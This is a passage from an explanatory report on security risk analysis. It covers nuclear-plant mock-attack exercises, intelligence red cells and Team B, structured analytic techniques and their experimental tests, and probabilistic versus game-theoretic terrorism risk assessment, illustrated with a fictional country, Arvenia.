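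Critics reply that a company should not run the test of its own defences. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compares the planned exercises to professional wrestling. The industry made a similar proposal around 1999, which Orrik called "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC's paper confirms part of the criticism, because none of the agency's three safeguards against conflicts of interest applies when it observes a company's exercise. The commissioners have told the staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the government's laser equipment and mock attackers, and to present a plan by June 2028.

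Lyman also doubts that the change is legal. Under the 2005 law, the NRC "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, and must mitigate conflicts of interest. The NRC could argue that it conducts the evaluation even if the company conducts the exercise, but it would still have to explain how it was mitigating the conflict of interest.

A scoring method that the industry is developing may also weaken the tests. It would limit how many of the DBT's features a single attack can combine, and the NRC would have to endorse it. The method is meant to keep attacks challenging but reasonable for a private guard force, and the Department of Energy uses a similar one. However, the DBT already describes what the NRC thinks a private force should be able to defeat. If the exercises use a weaker attacker, a win by the guards no longer shows that they could stop the attacker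 in the DBT. The GAO criticized the exercises for this in 2003.

Both sides have a point because mock attacks help guards learn and also give outsiders independent evidence that a site is secure. Plants already hold their own exercises every year, and guards can learn from these without any penalty from the NRC. The NRC's exercises are the main source of independent evidence, and they still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot see in a plant's written plans. The commissioners want the NRC to step in quickly if performance declines. Without the labels, however, the yearly report to Congress will no longer include the number of lost exercises, which would have been the simplest sign of a decline.

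## What do red cells do, and do they improve intelligence judgements?

A mock attack tests guards against the attackers in the DBT, so it cannot show that the DBT describes the wrong attackers. Arvenia's analysts judged that the militia was skilled with explosives, though it had never used that skill, and everything they knew about its plans came from one informer. If they were wrong, the mock attackers would have the wrong numbers and weapons, and the guards could win every exercise while the site remained unsafe. Somebody has to question the analysts' picture of the adversary before engineers use it to design the site's protection.

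Intelligence services give this job to groups called red cells or red teams. The names are confusing because security staff also use them for mock attack forces, and because the analysts in these groups do two different jobs. Some reason as the adversary would, taking on the militia's aims, money and grievances and asking what they would attack. Others argue against whatever their colleagues currently believe. An analyst who plays the militia's leader may share her colleagues' mistake about how many fighters he commands, while a critic would probably question that number first. But the critic might find every weakness in the evidence and never think of a new way into the reactor.

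### Team B

The most famous attempt to challenge the prevailing view took place in 1976. The CIA and other agencies regularly wrote a joint judgement for the president, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on Soviet nuclear forces. Critics thought these estimates were too reassuring. A board of outside advisers to the president proposed that independent experts study the same secret intelligence and write a rival assessment. CIA director William Colby rejected the idea in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it.

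Three outside teams took part. Two studied technical questions: the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. "Team B" usually refers to the third, which studied Soviet strategic objectives and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The organisers chose its members because they already took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did.

Pipes's team accused the CIA of mirror imaging, or assuming that foreign leaders reason like one's own. The team argued that CIA analysts counted missiles carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only to deter an attack. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

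This was a fair challenge, because satellites could not show Soviet intentions. But Team B was often badly wrong about weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also suggested that the Soviet navy might already have a system in service that could detect submarines by means other than sound. The team had found no evidence of such a system, and because it did not count that absence against the idea, it had no way to discover that it was mistaken.

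The Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 and criticised the choice of members, who represented only one segment of expert opinion. In 1989 a CIA review found that the official estimates of 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces, so Team B had pressed the CIA to be more pessimistic when it was already too pessimistic. The team's defenders reply that the team was assessing Soviet intentions, and that Soviet generals did prepare to fight a nuclear war. Even so, critics who all lean the same way will improve an estimate only if it is wrong in the direction they expect.

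### The CIA Red Cell

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission named a lack of imagination as the government's most important failure. The idea of using an aircraft as a weapon was already familiar, but the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never worked through such an attack from the terrorists' side. The Commission argued that if it had, its analysts would soon have noticed that the terrorists' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flying lessons would then have become a warning sign. In August 2001 the authorities in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who was training on a jumbo jet simulator, but nobody connected him with such a plot.

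The Commission wanted agencies to make imagination routine by thinking through possible surprise attacks, identifying the telltale signs of the most dangerous ones, collecting intelligence on those signs, and preparing defences. But it had the benefit of hindsight. A red cell working in 2000 might have imagined fifty plots with four warning signs each, and the agencies could not have watched for all 200 signs. The Commission's argument is strongest where one sign is both necessary for the attack and rare in ordinary life, such as jet training by people with no plans to become pilots.

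By then the CIA had already created a group for this purpose. According to an account reposted on the blog Isegoria, CIA director George Tenet called two senior colleagues to his office around midnight on 12 September 2001 and decided to form a team of contrarian thinkers. Clement writes on the CIA's website that the Red Cell consisted mainly of the agency's own analysts and at first concentrated on terrorist threats. Mark Henshaw, a novelist who spent three years in the Red Cell, explained the need for such a group in WORLD's *Red Cell insider*. He said that colleagues would probably have laughed at an analyst who, on 10 September, predicted the next day's attacks, and would have treated the same analyst as a prophet on 12 September.

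The Red Cell later took on subjects far from terrorism. *Red Team*, a set of teaching notes from the Council on Foreign Relations, offers students one of the Red Cell's memos as a model. WikiLeaks published the March 2010 memo, which is about European support for the war in Afghanistan. It warned that the French and German governments were relying on their voters' indifference to the war, and that this indifference could turn into active opposition if casualties rose. Such a memo can be useful even if the opposition never appears, because it gives officials time to prepare. This also makes it hard to say how often the Red Cell has been right.

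### A legal duty to consider alternatives

Congress made alternative analysis a legal requirement in December 2004. By then the agencies had also been wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and the Senate's intelligence committee had found that analysts did not use existing methods for challenging their shared assumptions. Section 1017 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis of their reports and conclusions. The section gives "red-team analysis" as the common name for this work.

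The Act's section on alternative analysis requires it only "as appropriate" and names no techniques, although writers on intelligence often say that the Act made particular ones compulsory. An agency can therefore comply by seriously challenging its most important judgements or by adding a paragraph of alternatives at the end of a report. The section also does not require anyone to check whether the challenges make intelligence more accurate.

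### Disagreement over bin Laden's house

In 2010 the CIA followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living there, but nobody had identified him. According to the journalists Mark Bowden and Peter Bergen, who interviewed many of the officials involved, the CIA's lead analyst put the probability that he was there at 95% in the spring of 2011, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Morell remembered the mistake about Iraqi weapons and thought the circumstantial evidence in that case had been stronger.

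Shortly before President Obama made his decision, Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, asked a small group of analysts who had not worked on the case to review the evidence. Their lowest estimate of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound was 40%. Obama concluded that the odds were about even and ordered the raid, in which American forces found and killed bin Laden.

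Finding bin Laden in the house was only weak evidence that the lead analyst's 95% was a better estimate than the red team's 40%, because an analyst who says 40% expects to find him in two out of five such houses. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that the two estimates were equally likely to be the better one. After learning that bin Laden was there, she should favour the 95% by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 70% to 30%.

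The review also showed Obama that the case for a raid did not depend on the most confident analyst being right. Leiter told him that even 40% was far better than any lead of the previous ten years. Arvenia's officials could use a red cell in the same way. If a sceptic's lowest credible figure for the militia still justifies the thicker vault door, they can buy the door without settling the argument about the figure.

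### Four techniques

Analysts outside a red cell can also question a judgement with structured analytic techniques, which organise their reasoning into explicit steps.

In devil's advocacy, a manager tells someone to make the best possible case against the prevailing view, whether or not that person believes the case. Arvenia's devil's advocate might argue that the protesters belong in the DBT because one of them has trained as a welder and their leader has just lost a vote to someone more violent.

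High-impact, low-probability analysis starts from an event that most analysts consider unlikely but that would do great harm. The analyst explains how it could happen and which signs would show it was becoming more likely. For example, Arvenia left air attack out of its DBT, but the militia has already stolen one helicopter. It would next need a pilot, so police could watch for attempts to recruit one.

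A what-if analysis assumes that an event has already happened and leaves aside how likely it was. Suppose the fuel store is three kilograms short and no alarm has sounded. An analyst working backwards to an explanation will probably think of the material handler and the falsified delivery records. Someone who asked "how would they break in?" might never think of either. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a real intelligence paper in which analysts from several agencies assumed that a damaging event had occurred and worked out what might have set it off, who might have done it and how.

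Analysis of competing hypotheses is the most elaborate of the four techniques. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Analysts list every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They rate how well each item fits each explanation, from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). They then add up only the negative ratings and choose the explanation with the least evidence against it.

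Suppose Arvenia's analysts want to know why the militia bought its drones. Their ratings might look like this:

| Evidence | To attack the reactor | To attack an army depot | To sell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The militia bought ten drones | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Its fighters practised dropping weights from them | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| A supporter photographed the reactor's fence | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| A supporter noted the guards' hours at a depot | −1 | +2 | −1 |
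| The informer has heard no talk of the reactor | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−1** | **−4** |

The positive ratings add up to 5 each for the reactor and the depot, so an analyst who looked only for support could believe either. The negative ratings favour the depot. The purchase fits all three explanations equally well, so it doesn't help the analysts choose, and they can drop that row.

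They should then check how much the answer depends on any one row. Without the informer's report, the reactor and the depot tie at −1. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the informer not having heard something, and he may be lying or too junior to know. A manager who read only "the militia will probably attack a depot" would not know this.

The table also shows some of the method's weaknesses. The militia has raided army depots many times and has never attacked a reactor. That record is strong evidence even before anyone looks at a drone, but the instructions don't cover how analysts should use such a base rate (how often something has happened before the new evidence arrives).

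Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object to ignoring the positive ratings. In their example, one explanation has four ratings of +2 and one of −2, while another has one +1, one −1 and three zeros. The rule favours the second, although almost nothing supports it. They suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but hardly any single report could refute the claim that a militia is planning a raid. Analysts therefore have to weigh the evidence on both sides.

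### What analysts do with the techniques

Artner and colleagues read 63 American intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and looked for signs of structured techniques. Their samples were small, and they offered the review as a trial of the approach:

| Papers | Number read | Number that used or mentioned a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers | 14 | 4 |
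| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues | 20 | 8 |

The papers that used techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while most of the others assumed that current trends would continue. But many of the techniques were alternative scenarios, which necessarily involve more than one outcome. The reviewers also knew which papers used techniques when they judged them, and they did not check whether the papers proved accurate.

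It is less clear why so few analysts use the techniques. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find them too slow. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and a third said they never used the techniques. He found no significant relation between use and time pressure. Analysts used the techniques more if they had training in them. Those who thought the techniques valuable also used them more, but this relation was weaker. People may cite lack of time when the real reason is something else, or lack of time may matter in some offices and not in others.

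Coulthart also reviewed research on 12 techniques, drawing a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. But Heuer's method depends on looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and in Coulthart's more detailed results, weighing the evidence seemed to matter more. An experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result.

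In a 2017 article, Coulthart described the evidence for the competing-hypotheses method as highly credible. Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted, because the earlier experiments were small, often lacked a proper control group, and hardly ever measured accuracy. The results were also mixed. In 2000, an American military college reported that structured testing of hypotheses clearly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In an experiment with 24 people, researchers at the Mitre Corporation found that the competing-hypotheses method reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among those with some experience, who had less bias to begin with.

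### A test with working analysts

Mandel and colleagues ran a more direct test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned 25 to learn and use the competing-hypotheses method. The other 25 worked as they liked and received the training afterwards.

Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and twelve facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They knew how common each feature was in each tribe. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities, assuming the twelve facts were independent: 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

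| Measure | Trained group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Named the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points, so both groups did only slightly better than guessing. The control group's smaller error could easily be due to chance, but training brought no visible gain in accuracy in this experiment. Mandel and colleagues add that the analysts' answers contained little information about which tribes were more likely than others, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

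The trained analysts were much better at recognising which facts were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 in the control group. But trained analysts who rated the facts well were no more accurate than the rest.

This is partly because nearly all of the trained analysts ignored the population shares, as did about half of the control group. By the task's figures, an analyst who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the shares would have ranked the Acanda most likely, at about 36%. The Acanda are actually the least likely, because they make up only 5% of the population.

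Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only the evidence against each tribe, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. One analyst applied the rating scale consistently. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, whereas every control analyst whose work the researchers could check was consistent on this point.

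The experiment was a limited test of the method, because the analysts had only half a day's training and an average of 14 months' experience, and most of them did not follow it. But analysts in an intelligence agency are also likely not to follow it. Army intelligence officers in an earlier study resisted the method even after training and repeated instructions. The procedure in the British defence ministry's own handbook also differs from Heuer's rule, because analysts add up scores for how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

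A defender could also object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages, and that the method is poorly suited to a task with such unequal population shares. Dhami and colleagues accept the second point. They reply to the first that real evidence is less clear and sometimes deliberately misleading, and that they see no reason why a method that did not help with an easy problem should help with a hard one. But the tribes problem may not be easier in every respect. It tests arithmetic, while for an analyst watching a militia the greater danger may be never thinking of the right explanation. The researchers removed that danger by supplying all four explanations.

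Later experiments also found little support for the method. Karvetski and Mandel (2023, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence, and found that the method did not make their probabilities more coherent. Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

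Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the layout of the table on 161 people. Giving each hypothesis its own row reduced confirmation bias, but Heuer's layout, which puts the hypotheses across the top, did not. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so the method may address a problem that many professionals don't have.

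### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting the analysts' answers instead of changing how the analysts worked. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and taking five points off each brings it to 100%. This correction alone reduced the whole group's average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to nine, and averaging only two or three analysts' answers achieved most of that gain.

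Part of the improvement is a mathematical effect that has little to do with insight. Correcting and averaging random numbers also moves them closer to the right answer, because extreme guesses cancel out. But the analysts also knew something that their individual errors had hidden. Averaging more analysts' judgements brought the tribes closer to their correct order, which did not happen with random numbers.

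A threat assessment could use this method with almost no extra work. Before they meet, three of Arvenia's analysts could each write down how many fighters they think the militia would send, and the officials could start from the average. If the analysts first gave their estimates in the meeting, the most senior might speak first and the others might adjust their numbers to his.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

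A devil's advocate may not believe what she argues, and psychologists have tested whether this matters. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that contained a person who truly disagreed with groups that contained an assigned critic. Some groups with an assigned critic didn't know the critic's real opinion, some knew that it matched the role, and some knew that it contradicted the role. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than all three. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more arguments for their original view.

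In Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth said that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending, but that finding a colleague honestly disagrees shocks them into thinking again. On this explanation, a dissenter helps even when she is wrong.

These results may be compatible with Coulthart's favourable verdict on devil's advocacy, since an assigned critic could be better than none but less useful than one who really disagrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Groups with a devil's advocate were less likely to keep putting money into a failing option, but only if their members had disagreed at the start. Similarly, when nine groups of students all used a shared version of the competing-hypotheses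 table, confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs.

The practical lesson is to look for people who already disagree before appointing someone to argue a view they don't hold. In Arvenia, the operator thought 15 attackers were too many, while the police wanted 18. Both had obvious interests at stake, but both believed what they said. One of the CIA papers that Artner and colleagues read set out two rival views of a country's political future, as "Team A" and "Team B", without saying whether any analyst held either view. Readers needed to know this, because a split among experts is evidence of uncertainty only if it is real.

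Sincere dissent isn't enough to improve intelligence judgements. The members of the original Team B believed what they wrote. Nemeth's experiments also measured how many good solutions people thought of, whereas an intelligence service needs to know which of several possibilities is true.

When nobody in a group disagrees, Nemeth recommends a practice used by an investment firm. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm's staff spend several days writing a detailed case against the purchase, then defend it under questioning. She considers this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter.

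### The practitioners' reply

Many people who teach and use the techniques think the experiments measure the wrong thing. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques are valuable to a commander because they show what the analysts know, what they don't, and how they arrived at their level of confidence. A commander who sees that a forecast depends on one informer can decide whether to trust that informer. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found in two experiments that writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson offered a similar defence of scenarios, answering that agencies use them to prepare officials for several futures, without trying to predict which will happen.

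Artner and colleagues compare this kind of intelligence to the work of a football scout, who helps a coach prepare for the opposing team but isn't expected to forecast the score. The comparison fits questions about future decisions better than questions about present facts. Whether the militia will be raiding reactors in five years depends on decisions nobody has made yet, so a range of possibilities is an honest answer. But the number of fighters it has today is a fact, and officials who must put one number in a DBT need that number to be close.

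The analysts' papers that Dhami and colleagues studied also weaken the argument from visibility. Nine of the 25 analysts reached a conclusion that their own table did not support, and a reader who studies such a table learns little about how the analyst reached that conclusion. The argument may still hold for simpler techniques, such as listing the assumptions behind a forecast and asking what would follow if each were false. But its proponents have offered little evidence that readers of such lists catch more mistakes, which an experiment could test as easily as accuracy.

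### When leaders listen

Micah Zenko, then a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, studied red teams in armies, intelligence agencies and companies for his book *Red Team* (2015). He concluded that their success depends less on technique than on their place in the organisation. The person in charge has to want the red team and show it. The team should be independent enough to reach unwelcome conclusions, yet know the institution well enough to make them relevant. It also needs access to decision-makers. Its members should be sceptical by temperament but tactful, since colleagues who feel insulted stop cooperating. They should also vary their methods, because people learn to discount objections they can predict.

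Zenko's remaining advice is for leaders, who must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he cited the Federal Aviation Administration, which did little about its own red team's findings. Leaders must also judge how often to use a red team. Bad habits return if they use one too rarely, but constant red teaming makes staff spend their time defending old decisions.

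These conditions are plausible, but Zenko drew them from interviews and selected cases, which cannot show that red teams that meet them do better than those that don't. The conditions also have more to do with whether leaders will listen to a red team than with whether it will be right. Team B had the CIA director's support, access to the secret files and a large influence on later policy debate, but its forecasts of Soviet weapons were worse than the ones it criticized.

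Arvenia could reduce that danger when it next reviews its DBT. Two or three analysts with different leanings, none of whom worked on the original assessment, could read the raw reports and write their own description of the militia before learning that the current figure is 15. If they arrive at 14 or 16, the officials have some reason for confidence, but if they arrive at 30, the officials need to find out why before they ask the engineers to calculate anything.

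## Can the probability of an attack be estimated when attackers adapt?

Arvenia's officials could use every method described so far and still not know how likely an attack is. The engineers' conditional risk of 0.28 assumes that the attackers come. That is enough for an operator who must defend one site against a given attacker. A government that has to divide its money between a reactor and a chemical works also wants to know which of them somebody is likely to attack. Many risk analysts therefore use a formula with three terms:

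Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the harm it would then do. Vulnerability is the same as 1 − P_E, so conditional risk is this formula without its first term. With invented figures for two Arvenian sites, the first term reverses the result:

| | Reactor | Chemical works |
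|---|---|---|
| Threat (chance of an attack in a year) | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Vulnerability | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Consequence (units of harm) | 1,000 | 100 |
| **Conditional risk** | **280** | **90** |
| **Risk per year** | **0.28** | **1.8** |

The reactor should get the money if the sites are ranked by conditional risk, which assumes that an attack occurs. Once the probability of an attack is included, the chemical works is more than six times as risky as the reactor. But nobody has ever attacked an Arvenian reactor, so the 0.001 probability of an attack on it is someone's judgment. If the true probability were 0.01, the reactor would again rank first.

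An assessment based on a design basis threat (DBT) leaves out the probability of an attack. Once officials have chosen which attackers to plan for, everyone treats the attack as certain. Engineers also assume that the attackers will take the weakest path, so their calculation already allows for attackers who respond to a stronger door by choosing another way in.

### A probability for every step

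In 2004 a presidential directive ordered an assessment of biological threats to the United States every two years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished the first in 2006, ranking 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from their use. The government meant the ranking to guide its biodefence spending.

The department took its method from reactor safety. Regulators once preferred to work without accident probabilities, but in the 1970s they began estimating them with event trees. An event tree starts with one event and branches at every point where things could go differently. Analysts give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along a path to find how likely that sequence is.

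The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the department's tree, which had 17 stages. The first was how often a terrorist group starts an attack. Later stages included the group's choice of target and agent, the authorities' chances to intercept it, and the detection of the attack. Experts supplied the thousands of probabilities needed for each agent. The largest tree for a single agent contained 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people.

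This method suits pumps and valves, because strengthening one pump doesn't make the one beside it more likely to fail. But many of the branches in the department's tree were decisions by terrorists, who can adapt to defenses.

### The 2008 review

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. The council's committee reported in 2008 that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

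The committee objected mainly that the department had made the probability of a terrorist choosing a course of action an input to the analysis, when it should be an output. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the model would predict more deaths from it but no greater chance that terrorists would choose it.

The same flaw can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose experts give terrorists a 60% chance of choosing an agent that would kill 1,000 people and a 40% chance of choosing one that would kill 800. The expected number of deaths is 920. A vaccine then cuts the first agent's toll to 100. If the probabilities are left unchanged, the model predicts that expected deaths will fall to 380. But if the terrorists hear about the vaccine and switch to the second agent, expected deaths fall only to 800.

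The committee also found errors unrelated to terrorists' choices. One formula was meant to give the expected number of attacks before the authorities stopped a group. For a group with a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the right answer is 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and the correction it offered gave 91. The classified assessment also reported risks only in relative terms. The department divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28 and did not report the total, so a new detector that cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any number in the ranking.

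In its response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) conceded one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results, and attributed the other supposed errors to the committee's misunderstanding. It also pointed out that the committee's own interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". A simpler analysis the department ran in parallel had agreed with 75% to 80% of the ranking.

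In response to the main objection, the department said that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated the probabilities. One member of the committee had defended this idea at a meeting in 2007. The reply fairly answers the charge that the assessment ignored intelligent attackers, but it doesn't solve the problem of the vaccine. A probability based on what terrorists would do in 2006 is right, at best, for the defences of 2006. To judge a new vaccine, the department would have to ask its experts for new probabilities.

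The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group in Washington, complained instead that the assessment emphasised high-consequence scenarios and paid little attention to what was known about adversaries' intentions and abilities. In its view, the results therefore did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other kinds of terrorism or with natural disease.

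### When the attacker knows more than the defender

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, extended the argument with the risk analyst Tony Cox. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, begin with attackers who learn the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Attackers who expect the defender to have prepared for the top two, and who think the bottom two too difficult, will choose the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attackers responded to it. Other attackers, unsure of their own judgement, might copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. In that case even a ranking drawn at random would turn out to be right, because the attackers would follow it.

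Secrecy would prevent both problems, so Brown and Cox also give an example in which the estimates never leak. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which reduces its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces each death toll to 200,000.

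B is the attacker's better bet, so a conventional analysis predicts B and recommends defending heavily against it. But the attacker may be able to find out before attacking whether B would work. If it would not, he switches to A, which nobody has defended. Brown and Cox calculate that the heavy defence against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, while light defences against both would save 576,000. Their figures also give the expected number of deaths in two other cases:

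| What the attacker can find out in advance | Heavy defence against B | Light defence against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.)

A defender who doesn't know which row applies cannot calculate a single correct probability for each attack. Brown and Cox recommend the robust choice, the one whose worst case is least bad. In this example, that is the light defence against both plans, because expected deaths never exceed 144,000.

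Probabilities can still help the defender in this example. If the defender is sure that one of the first two rows applies, the light defences are better when the chance that the attacker can test plan B is above 62.5%. The defender could ask experts for that probability, although they might find it just as hard to estimate as the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but they object to skipping this step and assigning a probability directly to the attack.

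They also draw a conclusion that their numbers don't support. They say the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, because he will sometimes discover that neither would work and give up. He gives up 28% of the time, but he attacks and succeeds the other 72%. Without research he succeeds only 60% of the time, so research leads to fewer attacks but more deaths.

Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. In another invented example, Brown and Cox divide the attackers into elite and ordinary members of a group:

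| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| **All attackers** | **505 of 1,100 (46%)** | **110 of 1,011 (11%)** |

A defender who cannot tell elite members from the others sees only the bottom row and spends the budget on stopping type A. But type B is easier for both kinds of attacker. Type A has a higher success rate only because the group has mostly used its elite members for those attacks. If the new defences push the group towards type B, its members will succeed about twice as often as before. The misleading estimate in this example is vulnerability, which engineers usually consider the more reliable of the two probabilities.

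### The case for keeping probabilities

Brown and Cox were replying to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Barry Ezell and colleagues had defended the department's approach. Neither side was neutral. Brown had helped write the critical review, while Ezell's co-authors included Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment for the department. Ezell and another co-author, Detlof von Winterfeldt, had also polled risk experts for the department in 2008. From that poll and a review of the literature, the department concluded that assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions was at worst scientifically debatable.

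Ezell and colleagues argued that no single method was likely to be enough to assess terrorism risk, and that event trees should be one of the methods used. They saw no fundamental difference between a probability about terrorists and one about an earthquake or a machine, in that each depends on what the person giving it knows at the time. Ezell later complained that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that his own article had admitted. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had not answered any of their examples.

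Ezell and colleagues are right that people can estimate the probability of a decision, as a poker player does when she judges whether an opponent is bluffing. But if she changes how she plays, her opponent may bluff more or less often, and her old estimate may no longer hold. Similarly, an expert's probability of an attack can be a reasonable summary of the danger under today's defences, which may be all a minister needs to compare terrorism with floods. It is a poor guide to how much a new defence would help, which the 2006 assessment was mainly meant to estimate.

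### Games between an attacker and a defender

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, is one way to calculate the attacker's choice. Suppose one guard protects two buildings, and an attack succeeds only if the guard is at the other building. The defender loses 10 units if an attack on the first building succeeds and 4 if an attack on the second does.

An analyst using the threat formula asks experts for the odds, and they estimate a 0.7 chance that the attacker will choose the first building and a 0.3 chance that he will choose the second. A guard at the first building prevents an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 at the second, so the guard always stands at the first. The attacker watches for a week and then attacks the second building, causing a loss of 4.

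The defender does better by choosing the guard's position at random each day. Let p be the probability that the guard is at the first building. An attack there costs the defender 10 × (1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second costs 4 × p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender makes them equal:

10 × (1 − p) = 4 × p, which gives p = 10/14, or about 0.71

The expected loss is then about 2.9 whichever building the attacker chooses. The odds of guarding each building have to reflect the buildings' values. If the defender tossed a coin to place the guard, the attacker would go to the first building and the expected loss would be 5, which is worse than leaving the guard there permanently.

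A game can also produce the probability of an attack. Suppose the attacker values the buildings as the defender does and loses 3, in money and captured comrades, whenever he attacks. He attacks if the guard never moves, because he gains 4. Against the random guard his expected gain is only 2.9, so he does not attack. The change in defence has lowered the probability of an attack from 1 to 0, which cannot happen in a formula with a fixed threat term.

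The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes three replacements for the bioterrorism assessment it reviews. The first keeps the event tree but has terrorists choose the most damaging branch wherever the decision is theirs. The second is a game between the government and the terrorists. In the third, the government invests in defences, the terrorists see them and choose the worst attack within their means, and the government limits the damage with what it has already bought. A computer searches for the investments that lead to the smallest loss.

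### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a game of this kind in August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the program, ARMOR. It randomizes when and where officers set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog patrols visit. Officers can adjust or override its schedule when local conditions require it.

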